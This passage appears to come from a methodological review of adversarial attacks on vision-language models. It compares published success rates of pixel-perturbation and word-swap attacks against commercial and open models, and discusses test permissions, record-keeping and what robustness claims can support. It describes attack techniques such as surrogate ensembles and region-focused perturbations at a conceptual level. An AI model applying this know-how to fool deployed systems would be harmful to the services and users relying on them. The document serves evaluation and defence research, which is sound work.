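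The paper also compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without extended reasoning. The pure transfer version succeeded in 64% of cases without it and 60% with it. As in the O-Attack results, extended reasoning gave no large protection.

The questions about covered regions seem to matter mainly on Claude. Removing them cut the success rate from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5 and from 85% to 83% on Gemini. VISTA also gives more weight to encoders with 32-pixel patches, which had worked best against Claude 3.7 in earlier tests. Removing this weighting lowered the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to 56%, so the weighting is not the main reason VISTA succeeds on that model.

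### Different laboratories, different results

VISTA's advantage on Claude depends on how badly older attacks did in the same experiment. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that M-Attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9% of cases. Nie and colleagues measured 42.8%, and Jia and colleagues 42.5%. The disagreement is more puzzling because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used the most lenient threshold for success.

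Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also used 100 pairs instead of 1,000, different surrogates, and a request for a description without a word limit. The small sample alone cannot explain the gap, since the 95% interval for their 9% runs only from 4.8% to 16.2%. The access route, image processing or model version may also have differed. Until someone finds the cause, the 9% is weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 resists older attacks.

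Smaller differences appear even between the two large studies. Nie and colleagues and Jia and colleagues ran the same six earlier attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two of the attacks, AnyAttack and COA, succeeded in less than 3% of cases in both studies. For the four stronger attacks, Nie and colleagues report higher success rates on all three models, by 0.3 to 16.1 percentage points. The two groups used different surrogate models for three of these four attacks. Both papers list the same five surrogates for the fourth, MPCAttack, but Nie and colleagues report a success rate of 76.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Jia and colleagues report 62.1%.

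On GPT-5.4, O-Attack succeeded in 77.2% of cases and IAU-FOA in 67.2%, but the four stronger earlier attacks also scored 4.5 to 8.2 points higher in the O-Attack study than in the IAU-FOA study. Most of O-Attack's 10-point lead may therefore come from differences in set-up. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same pairs, through the same endpoint and in the same week.

### Comparing successive releases

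The same caution applies to comparing a provider's old and new models. Jia and colleagues offer the best such comparison, because they ran three attacks on the same 1,000 pairs of pictures across several releases. They added the GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. The table gives success rates in percent at 16/255.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
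| GPT-5.4 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6 | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

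Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. All three attacks worked more often on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4, but less often on every GPT-5.6 model than on GPT-5.5. Their success rates fell by 4 to 7 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. They rose by 3 to 4 points from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash, which is about as much as chance could produce with 1,000 pairs.

Some neighbouring rows differ in model tier as well as release, as with Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, or Gemini Flash-Lite and Gemini Flash. The higher rates on Opus 4.8 than on Sonnet 4.6 therefore do not show that Anthropic's models became weaker over time. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are the same tier, as are Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, so these pairs allow a cleaner comparison between releases.

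A drop in the success rate shows that particular attacks work less well on the newer service, but not why. The provider may have trained the model to resist altered pictures, replaced its encoder with one less like the surrogates, or changed how it resizes images. Even a new style of description could affect the score, because the judge compares two of the model's own descriptions. If the only change is that the encoder is less like CLIP, an attacker with better-matched surrogates could raise the success rate again, as happened with Claude 3.7, which looked robust until researchers used surrogates with 32-pixel patches.

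The measured improvement between model versions also depends on the attack. M-Attack-V2's success rate was 29% to 46% lower, in relative terms, on the three GPT-5.6 models than on GPT-5.5, while IAU-FOA's was only 12% to 20% lower. A company that tested only with M-Attack-V2, the older attack, would overestimate how much robustness it gained by upgrading.

Fixed attacks are still useful as a regression test, a check that an update has not made things worse. The tester can keep the altered pictures, send the same files to each new release and record which ones succeed. Comparing results picture by picture is more sensitive than comparing two averages, because it removes the variation between easy and hard pictures. For example, if an update makes 150 pictures start to succeed and another 150 stop, the average success rate stays at 70%.

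M-Attack-V2 results also exist for GPT-6 models, but those attacks used a different set of surrogates, so the figures do not continue the table.

### Permission and records

A paid account gives a tester access, but not necessarily permission to attack the service. Nie and colleagues intend their method only for systems the tester is authorized to evaluate. A company may authorize tests of its own app, but the model behind the app belongs to the provider, and a relay service has its own terms. Testers should read the current terms of every company involved, keep a dated copy, and ask for written permission if the terms forbid adversarial testing or are unclear about it.

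A written agreement can set the endpoints, dates, maximum number of queries and kinds of pictures. It should also specify who can stop the test, who receives the findings and when the tester may publish them. A separate account helps the provider distinguish the test from a real attack and keeps any suspension from interrupting the company's normal service.

Good records let someone else repeat the test, or at least find out why a repetition gave a different result. Nie and colleagues recommend keeping the pairs of pictures, the captions used to build the attack, the random seeds, the model version, the settings and the raw answers. For an API test, the tester should also log:

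- the exact files sent, with their size, format and a checksum, a short code that reveals any later change to a file
- the full model identifier, the access route, and the date and time of each query
- the complete prompt, the temperature, the reasoning effort and the limit on the length of the answer
- every refusal, error message and repeated attempt
- the judge's model version, prompt and score for each answer

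A model's full identifier matters because short names are easy to confuse. In the O-Attack paper, "Gemini 3.1" stands for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The paper lists Grok 4.3 in its main results but Grok 4.1 in its question-answering results and list of identifiers, so readers cannot tell which model produced the 85.7% figure.

A provider may update a model without notice during a test that lasts several days, and the tester can't detect this from records alone. The tester can set aside about 50 clean and 50 altered pictures and send them several times on the first day to measure how much the answers normally vary. The tester can then send the same pictures each day, with the same settings, and check whether the answers shift by more than that. If they do, the tester should report results from before and after the shift separately.

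## Finding which part of the model failed

When an attack succeeds, the fault may lie in the image encoder, the text encoder, the layers that combine their outputs, or the language model that writes the answer. It may also lie in the test, for instance if a swapped word has made the caption false. To find the cause, a tester changes one factor, keeps everything else fixed and compares the failures, ideally query by query. If image changes and word changes each cause failures on 20% of queries, the averages do not show whether the same queries failed both times.

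### Image changes, word changes or both

Shen and colleagues made this comparison with RAO, using CLIP as the surrogate and TCL as the target. The table gives success rates in percent.

| What the attack changes | Image-to-text queries | Text-to-image queries |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 13.91 | 18.71 |
| Text only | 20.13 | 40.38 |
| Both | 33.83 | 53.00 |

Word changes did more damage in both directions, but this doesn't show that the text encoder is TCL's weaker part, because the two budgets have no common unit. The image budget allows a tiny shift in every colour value, while a single word can be a tenth of a caption and may name its main object. A larger pixel budget would raise the figures in the first row, so the choice of budgets can decide which attack appears stronger.

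The image changes also had to transfer from CLIP. Liu and colleagues report the success rates, in percent, of two standard attacks on image-to-text queries. The attacks, PGD on images and BERT-Attack on words, used the same budgets and four surrogates.

| Surrogate | Image only, on TCL | Text only, on TCL | Image only, on CLIP | Text only, on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 3.06 | 12.64 | 8.96 | 29.33 |
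| TCL | 77.87 | 14.54 | 7.48 | 29.69 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 4.85 | 11.80 | 70.92 | 28.34 |
| CLIP (ResNet-101) | 4.00 | 12.33 | 1.10 | 27.12 |

With TCL's own gradients, image changes succeeded 78% of the time and word changes 15%. With CLIP's gradients, word changes succeeded more often than image changes. The low image-only figures in RAO's ablation therefore probably reflect how much the two image encoders differ, and are not evidence that TCL's image encoder is robust.

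Word changes succeeded 12% to 15% of the time on TCL and 27% to 30% on CLIP, whichever surrogate model chose the words. All four models may share weaknesses in handling text, but the new words may also have made the captions worse for any reader.

The last row of RAO's ablation combines image and word changes, so it can show whether they reinforce each other. If the two caused failures independently, together they would break $1-(1-0.1391)(1-0.2013)$, or 31%, of image-to-text queries and 52% of text-to-image queries. They actually broke 34% and 53%, so there is little sign that they reinforce each other.

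*VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) computed attacks on public pre-trained models and tested them on versions fine-tuned for particular tasks. The method first alters the image to disturb the pre-trained model's representations in every block. If that fails, it swaps one word in the text and keeps the clean image. If that also fails, it combines image and text changes. The limit on pixel changes was 16/255 for most tasks and 4/255 for locating objects.

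Image changes alone succeeded more often than word changes alone in 12 of 13 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was BLIP on NLVR2, a test of reasoning about photographs, where word changes succeeded in 33% of cases and image changes in 27%. The overall pattern doesn't contradict RAO's ablation, given the larger pixel budgets.

On question answering with a model called OFA, image changes alone succeeded in 54% of cases, word changes alone in 10%, and the full method in 79%. Even if image changes and word changes succeeded on entirely different cases, at least 14% of cases failed only when the attack combined the two. This could mean that the layers relating words to image regions are a weak point. But the combined stage also tries many pairs on the target model, so some of the extra successes may come from having more attempts.

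Yin and colleagues also compared attacks on the image encoder with attacks on the transformer that combines image and text. Attacking only ViLT's image encoder worked poorly on NLVR2. This is weak evidence about image encoders in general, because ViLT's is just a linear transformation of the image patches, and the later transformer does nearly all the processing.

Testers can locate a weakness more directly by replacing one encoder at a time while keeping the attack and its budget fixed. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained CLIP encoders to resist small changes and combined them with standard ones. Only the combinations with two resistant encoders withstood both image and text attacks. When the attack could change one character, a resistant text encoder raised accuracy on a news classification task from 44.5% to 63.3%. If replacing the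 text encoder reduces failures much more than replacing the image encoder, the text encoder probably contributed more to them. However, training may have worked better for one replacement than for the other, which would also affect the comparison.

### When a swapped word changes the meaning

A lower ranking is not an error if the new word makes the caption false, and the attack papers offer little human evidence on how often that happens. Shen and colleagues report no human check, and Liu and colleagues state that they used no human subjects. Limiting the change to one word does not guarantee that the caption stays true. The universal attack by Zhang and colleagues inserts trigger words from the training captions without requiring the new word to resemble the old one.

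Yin and colleagues hired crowd workers to judge whether the model's answers were right for the original questions. This does not show whether the altered questions had the same meaning as the originals. In one of the paper's examples of a successful attack, "small" becomes "cute".

The workers' verdicts also raise doubts about the success rate. They judged 44% of 650 answers definitely wrong and 47% definitely correct, although the automatic success rate for that model and dataset was 78%. One likely reason is that the automatic rule accepts only the most common human answer and counts any other answer, even a reasonable one, as wrong.

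The most relevant human ratings come from research on text alone. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers 100 word substitutions from each of four attacks, with the surrounding words. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), and only 7% of those from BERT-Attack, which many attacks on image-text matching use.

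TextFooler uses the same kind of synonym list as RAO and HQA-VLAttack, but with a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.4. Requiring whole sentences to be similar was no better a safeguard. The BAE attack required a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, yet only 3% of its substitutions scored above 5. Yin and colleagues use a similar rule with a threshold of 0.95.

Hauser and colleagues then required BERT-Attack's new words to have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the originals. The attack's success rate on news articles fell from 79% to 21%, so most of its successes had depended on less similar substitutes. These figures may not carry over directly to photo captions, because the attacks chose words to fool a text classifier on news articles and reviews. The paper's best-known claim, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks change the meaning, applies to attacks that swap several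 words, so it would overstate the problem for attacks limited to one swap.

An attack can change characters instead of words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose this approach partly because an earlier study had found that 56.5% of its word-level attacks changed the meaning. Changing a single character can also change the meaning, for example by turning "horse" into "house", so in their retrieval tests they ruled out changes that create a new English word.

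For image-text matching, raters should see the photograph and the altered caption and decide whether the caption is still true. This is better than asking whether two words are synonyms, because "person" is not a synonym for "man" but can replace it without making a caption false. For text-to-image queries, raters should also see the picture that the model ranked first. If that picture fits the altered caption as well as the original photograph does, the model has made no mistake.

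This check could reverse the order in RAO's ablation. If raters accepted only a quarter of the text-only failures on image-to-text queries as real errors, the failure rate would drop from 20% to 5%, below the 14% for image changes.

### One task against another

If an attack harms one task much more than another, the tasks may depend on different information in the image. For instance, the examples that RAO altered for retrieval also reduced accuracy at locating objects (visual grounding) by 25% to 27% of its clean value on three test sets. They reduced captioning scores by 10% to 22%, depending on the measure.

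The difference between the grounding and captioning results may reflect how well the attack transfers rather than what the tasks need, because the grounding model was a version of ALBEF, the surrogate, while the captioning model was BLIP. The grounding model also reads a phrase that the attack may have altered, whereas the captioning model uses only the image. The results therefore don't establish that the attack mainly damages the link between phrases and image regions.

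The grounding results also show why a drop in accuracy should be compared with the model's clean accuracy. The model lost about 25% of its clean accuracy on both the test set about people and the one about other objects. The drop in percentage points was larger for people (16.6, compared with 11.7 for other objects) because the model was better at finding people to begin with.

Comparing two tasks on similar versions of one model makes it somewhat easier to locate a failure. In Yin and colleagues' tests of OFA, attacks that altered the image succeeded in 54% of cases on question answering and 29% on visual entailment, under the same limit on pixel changes. The lower rate may mean that entailment needs less visual detail, but entailment also has only three possible answers, so the model has fewer ways to be wrong.

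Error rates under attack can hide a difference between tasks because they include errors the model already makes on clean images. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested their attack, GDA, on LLaVA. Under attack, LLaVA misclassified 65.2% of images and wrongly answered 64.2% of questions about text in photographs. Its error rates on clean images were 7.2% and 51.2%, so GDA added 58 percentage points of error to the classification task and 13 to the reading task. GDA may disrupt object recognition more than reading, but the classification images came from CIFAR-10 and are only 32 pixels wide before enlargement, so the type of image may matter as much as the task.

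### The whole image against its parts

An attack can push the model's summary of the whole image away from the caption, or it can target the patches that show specific objects the caption mentions. If the second kind adds many failures, the model may be representing individual objects poorly.

GDA combines a global part and a local part. The global part separates the image from its caption and from its original representation. The local part takes each noun phrase, finds the patches that match it and changes their representations. Adding the local part raised the success rate from 44.2% to 48.8% on LLaVA and from 28.7% to 35.4% on InternVL3, but only from 30.0% to 31.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. No run used the local part alone, so it is unclear how well it would work without the global part.

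GDA then concentrates its changes on the regions that best match the caption, which raised the three success rates to 55.4%, 41.2% and 39.0%. However, the stated budget of 8/255 is an average over the image in the paper's allocation formula. With the default settings, a pixel with three times the average relevance may change by 20.8/255. Some of the gain may therefore come from allowing larger changes where they matter most. A fairer test would alter equal areas inside and outside the relevant regions, with the same limit on every pixel.

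Heat maps can mislead when used to find the failed region. The GDA paper compares the 20% of image patches that matter most to LLaVA with the 20% that matter most to CLIP-L/14, the type of encoder LLaVA uses. The number of patches in both groups divided by the number in either is 0.112. Two groups picked at random would score about 0.111, because they would share 4% of the patches and together cover 36%. A map of what the encoder attends to may therefore be almost no help in identifying what the full model uses.

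Masking parts of the image gives more direct evidence. Masking patches that matched the caption removed more of the original keywords from LLaVA's new descriptions than masking the same number of random patches. This shows that the information in those patches matters, but not that small changes there are especially harmful.

### One surrogate family against another

If attacks built with one family of encoders work much better than attacks built with others, the target may have inherited a weakness from that family. LLaVA is a good test case because its encoder is known. GDA succeeded against LLaVA in 55.4% of cases with CLIP-L/14 as the surrogate, 36.6% with the smaller CLIP-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2.

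Even the 19.6% may be too high. For captioning, the paper counts an attack as successful if a judge model labels the description as no longer fitting the image, but it gives no failure rate for clean images. It also measures how similar each image is to LLaVA's description of it. The average was 0.3151 for clean images and 0.3161 after the DINOv2 attack, so by this measure the attack did no harm.

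GDA depends on matching images to text, which DINOv2 never learned to do, but this cannot be the whole reason GDA works better with CLIP. An older attack in the same comparison, which uses only image features, also succeeded more often with CLIP-L/14 (38.4% of cases) than with DINOv2 (16.4%). The comparison points to the encoder but doesn't identify which of its properties is responsible, because the surrogates differ in training data and architecture as well as family.

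With an open target, the tester can also check where an attack fails. The altered pixels must change the target encoder's output, and that change must carry through the later layers to affect the answer. If the encoder's output hardly changes, the attack has failed to transfer between encoders. If the output changes a lot but the answer stays correct, the later layers were robust to the change.

### Tests that use no attack

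Attacks on captions test whether a model reacts too strongly to a change that should not matter. Compositional benchmarks detect the opposite failure, where a model does not react to a change in meaning. They use ordinary photographs to test whether the model connects words to the right objects, attributes and relations.

Winoground has 400 items, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). Each has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, like "the dog chasing the cat" and "the cat chasing the dog". An item counts towards a model's group score only if the model scores both correct image-caption pairs higher than both incorrect ones. Random scoring would meet this condition one time in six.

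When Winoground appeared in 2022, every model tested scored near chance. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (March 2026) reported a group score of 66.0, the best at the time for an open-source system. The method works over several turns with the model and uses scene graphs, which list the objects in a caption and how they relate. The improvement may therefore come from better reasoning rather than better alignment in the encoders. *Long Story Short* (2025) concluded that compositional reasoning was still far from solved for contrastive models such as CLIP.

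A wrong answer on Winoground can also come from an image that is hard to make out, an ambiguous caption, or the form of the question. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) turned a small subset of Winoground into yes/no questions. LLaVA was right on 90% of the questions whose answer was "yes" but on fewer than 20% of those whose answer was "no". A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything may have a bias in how it answers rather than a fault in how it relates words to images.

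ARO, a much larger benchmark, tests among other things whether a model can detect swapped adjectives, as when a crouching cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouching door. Its wrong captions are often so odd that a language model could reject them without seeing the image. SugarCrepe uses a language model to write more natural wrong captions, which replace, swap or add objects, attributes and relations. SugarCrepe has only one image per item, as *COCO-Tree* (2025) points out, so it tests whether a model can choose the right caption for an image but not the right image for a caption.

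*RoCOCO* (2023) comes closer to an attack because it replaces words in captions to break their meaning and checks whether models still match the captions to images. In one experiment, BLIP ranked captions first even with four of their words replaced at random. These captions often still contained one correct keyword, such as "motorcyclist".

Word attacks and compositional benchmarks can score the same behaviour in opposite ways. If the caption of a black dog is changed from "black dog" to "white dog" and the model's similarity score falls, SugarCrepe would count this as correct, while a word attack could count it as a failure. A model that ignored adjectives would look robust to the attack and do badly on SugarCrepe. The Hard Positive benchmark, which *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) uses alongside ARO and SugarCrepe,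 helps to separate oversensitivity to wording from insensitivity to meaning, because it changes captions without changing what they mean. A sound model's similarity score should stay the same for these captions and fall for SugarCrepe's wrong ones.

The attacks and the benchmarks cannot replace each other. One-word attacks do not change word order, so they cannot reveal that a model ignores it. Pixel attacks can miss this fault too, because a model may reliably recognise a dog and a cat without representing which is chasing which. The benchmarks use clean photographs, so they cannot show whether a model would still match an image and caption correctly after a pixel change of 2/255.

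A tester could alter the pixels of SugarCrepe's images and keep the captions fixed. If it takes a smaller pixel change to make the model confuse attributes than to make it confuse objects, the attack may be destroying fine detail first. The correct caption may also have a smaller lead over the wrong one on attribute questions before the attack, so the tester should compare attribute and object questions with similar starting leads.

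## What a test result proves and what it does not

A properly run transfer attack can show by itself that a model has a weakness. Concluding that the model is robust, that it is safer than a rival, or that its users are at risk requires extra assumptions, which are often false.

### An attack succeeded, so the model has a weakness

This argument has four premises:

1. The model handled the original input correctly.
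2. The altered input stays within the stated budget.
3. The right answer is the same for the altered input as for the original.
4. The model gives a wrong answer for the altered input.

If all four conditions hold, a single example proves that at least one allowed change makes the model fail, and no later test of the same model can overturn that. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to find only one successful attack, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

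Most objections dispute a premise. For instance, a swapped word can make a caption false, which violates the third premise. Pixel changes can also cast some doubt on that premise. When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's changes, they saw outlines of the target picture. In one case the original showed a toy fire engine and the target showed geese on water. Several models described the altered picture as geese or ducks next to a colourful dock or boat. If the picture does contain a faint goose, a model that mentions one is not entirely wrong. The natural reply is that people still see a toy fire engine, so a description that leaves it out is an error. A tester can check this by asking people to describe the altered picture without showing them the original.

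The conclusion is also a narrow one. Every classifier fails if the allowed change is large enough, so a success means little without its budget. Nor does it show how many other inputs have the same problem. Let $R_\epsilon$ be the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every change within the budget $\epsilon$, and $\hat R_\epsilon$ the share that it gets right under the attacks the tester tried. Then

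$$R_\epsilon \le \hat R_\epsilon$$

A better attack can lower the measured robustness $\hat R_\epsilon$ towards the true value but never below it. The test therefore gives a maximum for the model's robustness, not the guaranteed minimum a developer would like. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes such scores as potentially loose bounds "in the wrong direction".

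### The attacks failed, so the model is robust

This inference relies on the assumption that the attacks would have found a harmful change if one existed. Results from Nie and colleagues show that this assumption can be badly wrong. The table gives success rates in percent at 16/255.

| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | LLaVA-v1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack (COA) | 1 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
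| AnyAttack | 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| M-Attack | 3 | 29.1 | 38.2 | 73.9 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 46.5 | 66.7 | 89.5 |
| O-Attack | 3 | 77.2 | 80.9 | 95.5 |

COA and AnyAttack were both new in 2025, and *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2025) presented COA as having superior transferability. A tester who used only these two attacks would have reported that GPT-5.4 resisted about 98% of attempts, but O-Attack fooled the same model more than three times out of four.

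The attack method seems to matter more than the number of surrogates. COA had only one surrogate and O-Attack had three, but AnyAttack also had three, though different ones, and M-Attack had the same three as O-Attack and still reached only 29.1%. With a single surrogate, O-Attack averaged 60.0% on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4. Even if the surrogates explained the whole gap, a failed attack would not show that a model is robust, because a poor choice of surrogate can make an attack fail on a vulnerable model.

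The last column shows that COA hardly ever fooled LLaVA either, although other attacks do so easily. A tester could have noticed this warning sign without O-Attack. An attack that fails on a model known to be vulnerable cannot show that another model is robust, so testers should try each attack on an easy target first. Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 50% chance of being vulnerable. If the attack exposes 95% of vulnerable models, its failure lowers that probability to about 5%. If it exposes only 10% of them, the probability falls only to 47%.

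Retrieval results follow the same pattern. Shen and colleagues used CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and averaged each attack's success rate on three other models, over both search directions. The averages were 23.29% for Co-Attack, which dates from 2022, 29.40% for SGA, 47.84% for HQA-VLAttack and 56.16% for RAO. The target models were the same throughout, but their measured vulnerability more than doubled depending on the attack. The suspected copying error in Co-Attack's figures makes little difference, since *MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025) reports a separate run in which Co-Attack averages about 26% on the same three models.

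White-box results show that even 56% is far from the worst case. When RAO used each model's own gradients, it succeeded on at least 99.7% of queries on all four models. Nearly every query therefore had a harmful change within the budget, but Co-Attack's transferred changes failed on most of those queries. Some of RAO's successes may come from swapped words that made captions false, but pixel changes alone can be enough. In the *MAA* paper, SGA's image changes alone succeeded on 98% of image-to-text queries against CLIP ViT-B/16, whose gradients it used, and on 5% against ALBEF.

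White-box attacks can also fail on a vulnerable model. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a simple example. If a classifier is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing all the classifier's scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any decision, and the attack starts to work.

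Such failures misled many researchers who proposed defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partly. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from 35 papers with a fixed set of four attacks. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

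When skilled people with full access and knowledge of the defence try hard to break a model and fail, their failure is evidence of robustness, though not proof. For example, Athalye and colleagues attacked a model that had trained on adversarial examples. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and they found no reason to reject its designers' claims. A broken defence is not necessarily worthless. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences and stresses that some versions of the underlying techniques may still improve robustness.

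### What a thousand failures show

If an attack never succeeds in a test, the rule of three gives an upper limit for its true success rate. Suppose that the attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent trial. The chance of no success in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a success, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%, or 3 divided by 1,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996.

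COA had no successes against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 1,000 image pairs, so its success rate on pairs of that kind is probably below 0.3%. That limit applies only to COA, and Gemini can still be vulnerable to other attacks. O-Attack's success rate against the same model was 80.9%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of images tested. Results from a thousand holiday photographs reveal little about how the model handles receipts or X-rays. A thousand pairs built from 50 photographs also amount to fewer than a thousand independent trials. If the attack is a universal perturbation, all thousand trials test the same pattern.

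Even an error rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 errors in a million attacked pictures. An attacker who finds a picture that works can also send it repeatedly instead of drawing new ones at random.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar calculation to argue for adversarial tests. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure. An attack searches for the rare failure directly, but the rule of three cannot measure how well it searches.

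### Model A resisted better than model B, so A is safer

To conclude this, the tester has to assume that the two models would rank in the same order under other attacks, surrogates and budgets. The table shows three pairs of models whose order changes. The figures are attack success rates in percent, so lower means more resistant. The first four rows come from Nie and colleagues, and the last two are Shen and colleagues' results for image-to-text queries.

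| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, 16/255 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 66.7 | Grok: 79.6 |
| MPCAttack, 16/255 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 77.6 | Grok: 66.3 |
| M-Attack, 8/255 | Kimi K2.5: 2.0 | GPT-5.4: 16.0 |
| M-Attack, 16/255 | Kimi K2.5: 49.5 | GPT-5.4: 29.1 |
| RAO made on CLIP ViT-B/16, 2/255 | ALBEF: 32.0 | CLIP ResNet-101: 83.5 |
| RAO made on TCL, 2/255 | ALBEF: 69.1 | CLIP ResNet-101: 66.4 |

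Changing only the attack can reverse whether Gemini or Grok looks more resistant. The surrogate models may explain the reversal, since MPCAttack adds DINOv2 and a small MLLM to its CLIP models. For M-Attack, the perturbation budget matters just as much. Of six commercial models, Kimi K2.5 was the hardest to fool at 8/255 and the easiest at 16/255. The results at 8/255 probably come from only 100 images, but a difference of 14 points is too large to attribute to chance. ALBEF's large advantage over CLIP ResNet-101 disappears when the surrogate is TCL, a close relative of ALBEF. Both models fail almost every time under white-box attacks.

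Some rankings are more stable across attacks. Each of the five stronger attacks that Nie and colleagues ran succeeded less often against ByteDance's Seed 2.0 than against any of the other 23 models, with success rates from 12.6% for M-Attack to 49.2% for O-Attack. That is decent evidence that Seed 2.0 is harder to fool with this kind of attack. But the five results are not independent, because all five attacks use the same three CLIP models as surrogates, some with additions. Better-matched surrogates could raise the rates, as they did for Claude 3.7.

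Even if the models' ranking by attack success rate holds, the model with the lower rate may not give more right answers. Suppose model A gets 60% of clean questions right and an attack spoils a tenth of those answers, leaving 54%. Model B gets 90% right and the attack spoils three tenths, leaving 63%. A has the lower attack success rate, but B is right more often both with and without the attack. The word "safer" also covers faults that pixel attacks do not measure, such as confusing who is chasing whom in an ordinary photograph. A tester can fairly say that A was harder to fool with the named attacks at the named budgets.

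### The model fails under small pixel changes, so its users are at risk

For the failure to put users at risk from an attacker, four more things have to be true:

1. Someone can get altered image files into the system that the users rely on.
2. That person gains something from a wrong answer.
3. Small pixel changes suit that person better than the alternatives.
4. The wrong answer does harm before anyone corrects it.

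Gilmer and colleagues mainly dispute the third point. Researchers often justify their work with the example of a stop sign that someone has subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need an altered input that nobody can distinguish from the original, and did not find a compelling example.

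"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sorts attackers by what they are free to do. The most restricted must make an undetectable change to a picture they did not choose. Others may change a given picture visibly as long as its content stays the same, or send any picture that does not look suspicious, or send any picture with the required content. The least restricted can send anything. A dishonest customer of an insurance app only has to avoid suspicion, so they could compute a pixel change or photograph someone else's damaged car.

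*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues failed to identify any real attackers who use gradients, a result summed up in their paper's slogan, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and finds several reasons to doubt their practical importance. In some, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. In others, academics attacked a working system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it.

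Some of this evidence carries over poorly to image apps. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, partly because outsiders cannot query the detectors and the detectors' input features constrain one another. But an image app accepts files from any customer, and pixels can vary freely. The attacks also now take little computing. O-Attack takes about 245 seconds per picture on one consumer graphics card, and a faster version takes 86 seconds and still averages 71.7% on six commercial models. With public code, an attacker does not need to understand gradients. The lack of known cases is still a reason to think the risk is low in many settings, but a weaker one than it was in 2023.

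Carlini and colleagues accept that tight limits on pixel changes do not match real threats well, but argue that a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. This nearly follows by logic, because an attacker with more freedom can usually make the small changes too. But it doesn't show that anyone has a reason to make them. It is even less safe to infer that a model is robust because it withstands small pixel changes, since it may fail under other changes that people barely notice. Shifting a whole photograph by one pixel, for instance, can change the colour values along sharp edges by far more than 16/255.

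If ordinary noise causes the same errors, users could also be at risk without an attacker. A tester has to measure the effect of noise separately, on naturally degraded pictures.

### Which attacker should a test imitate?

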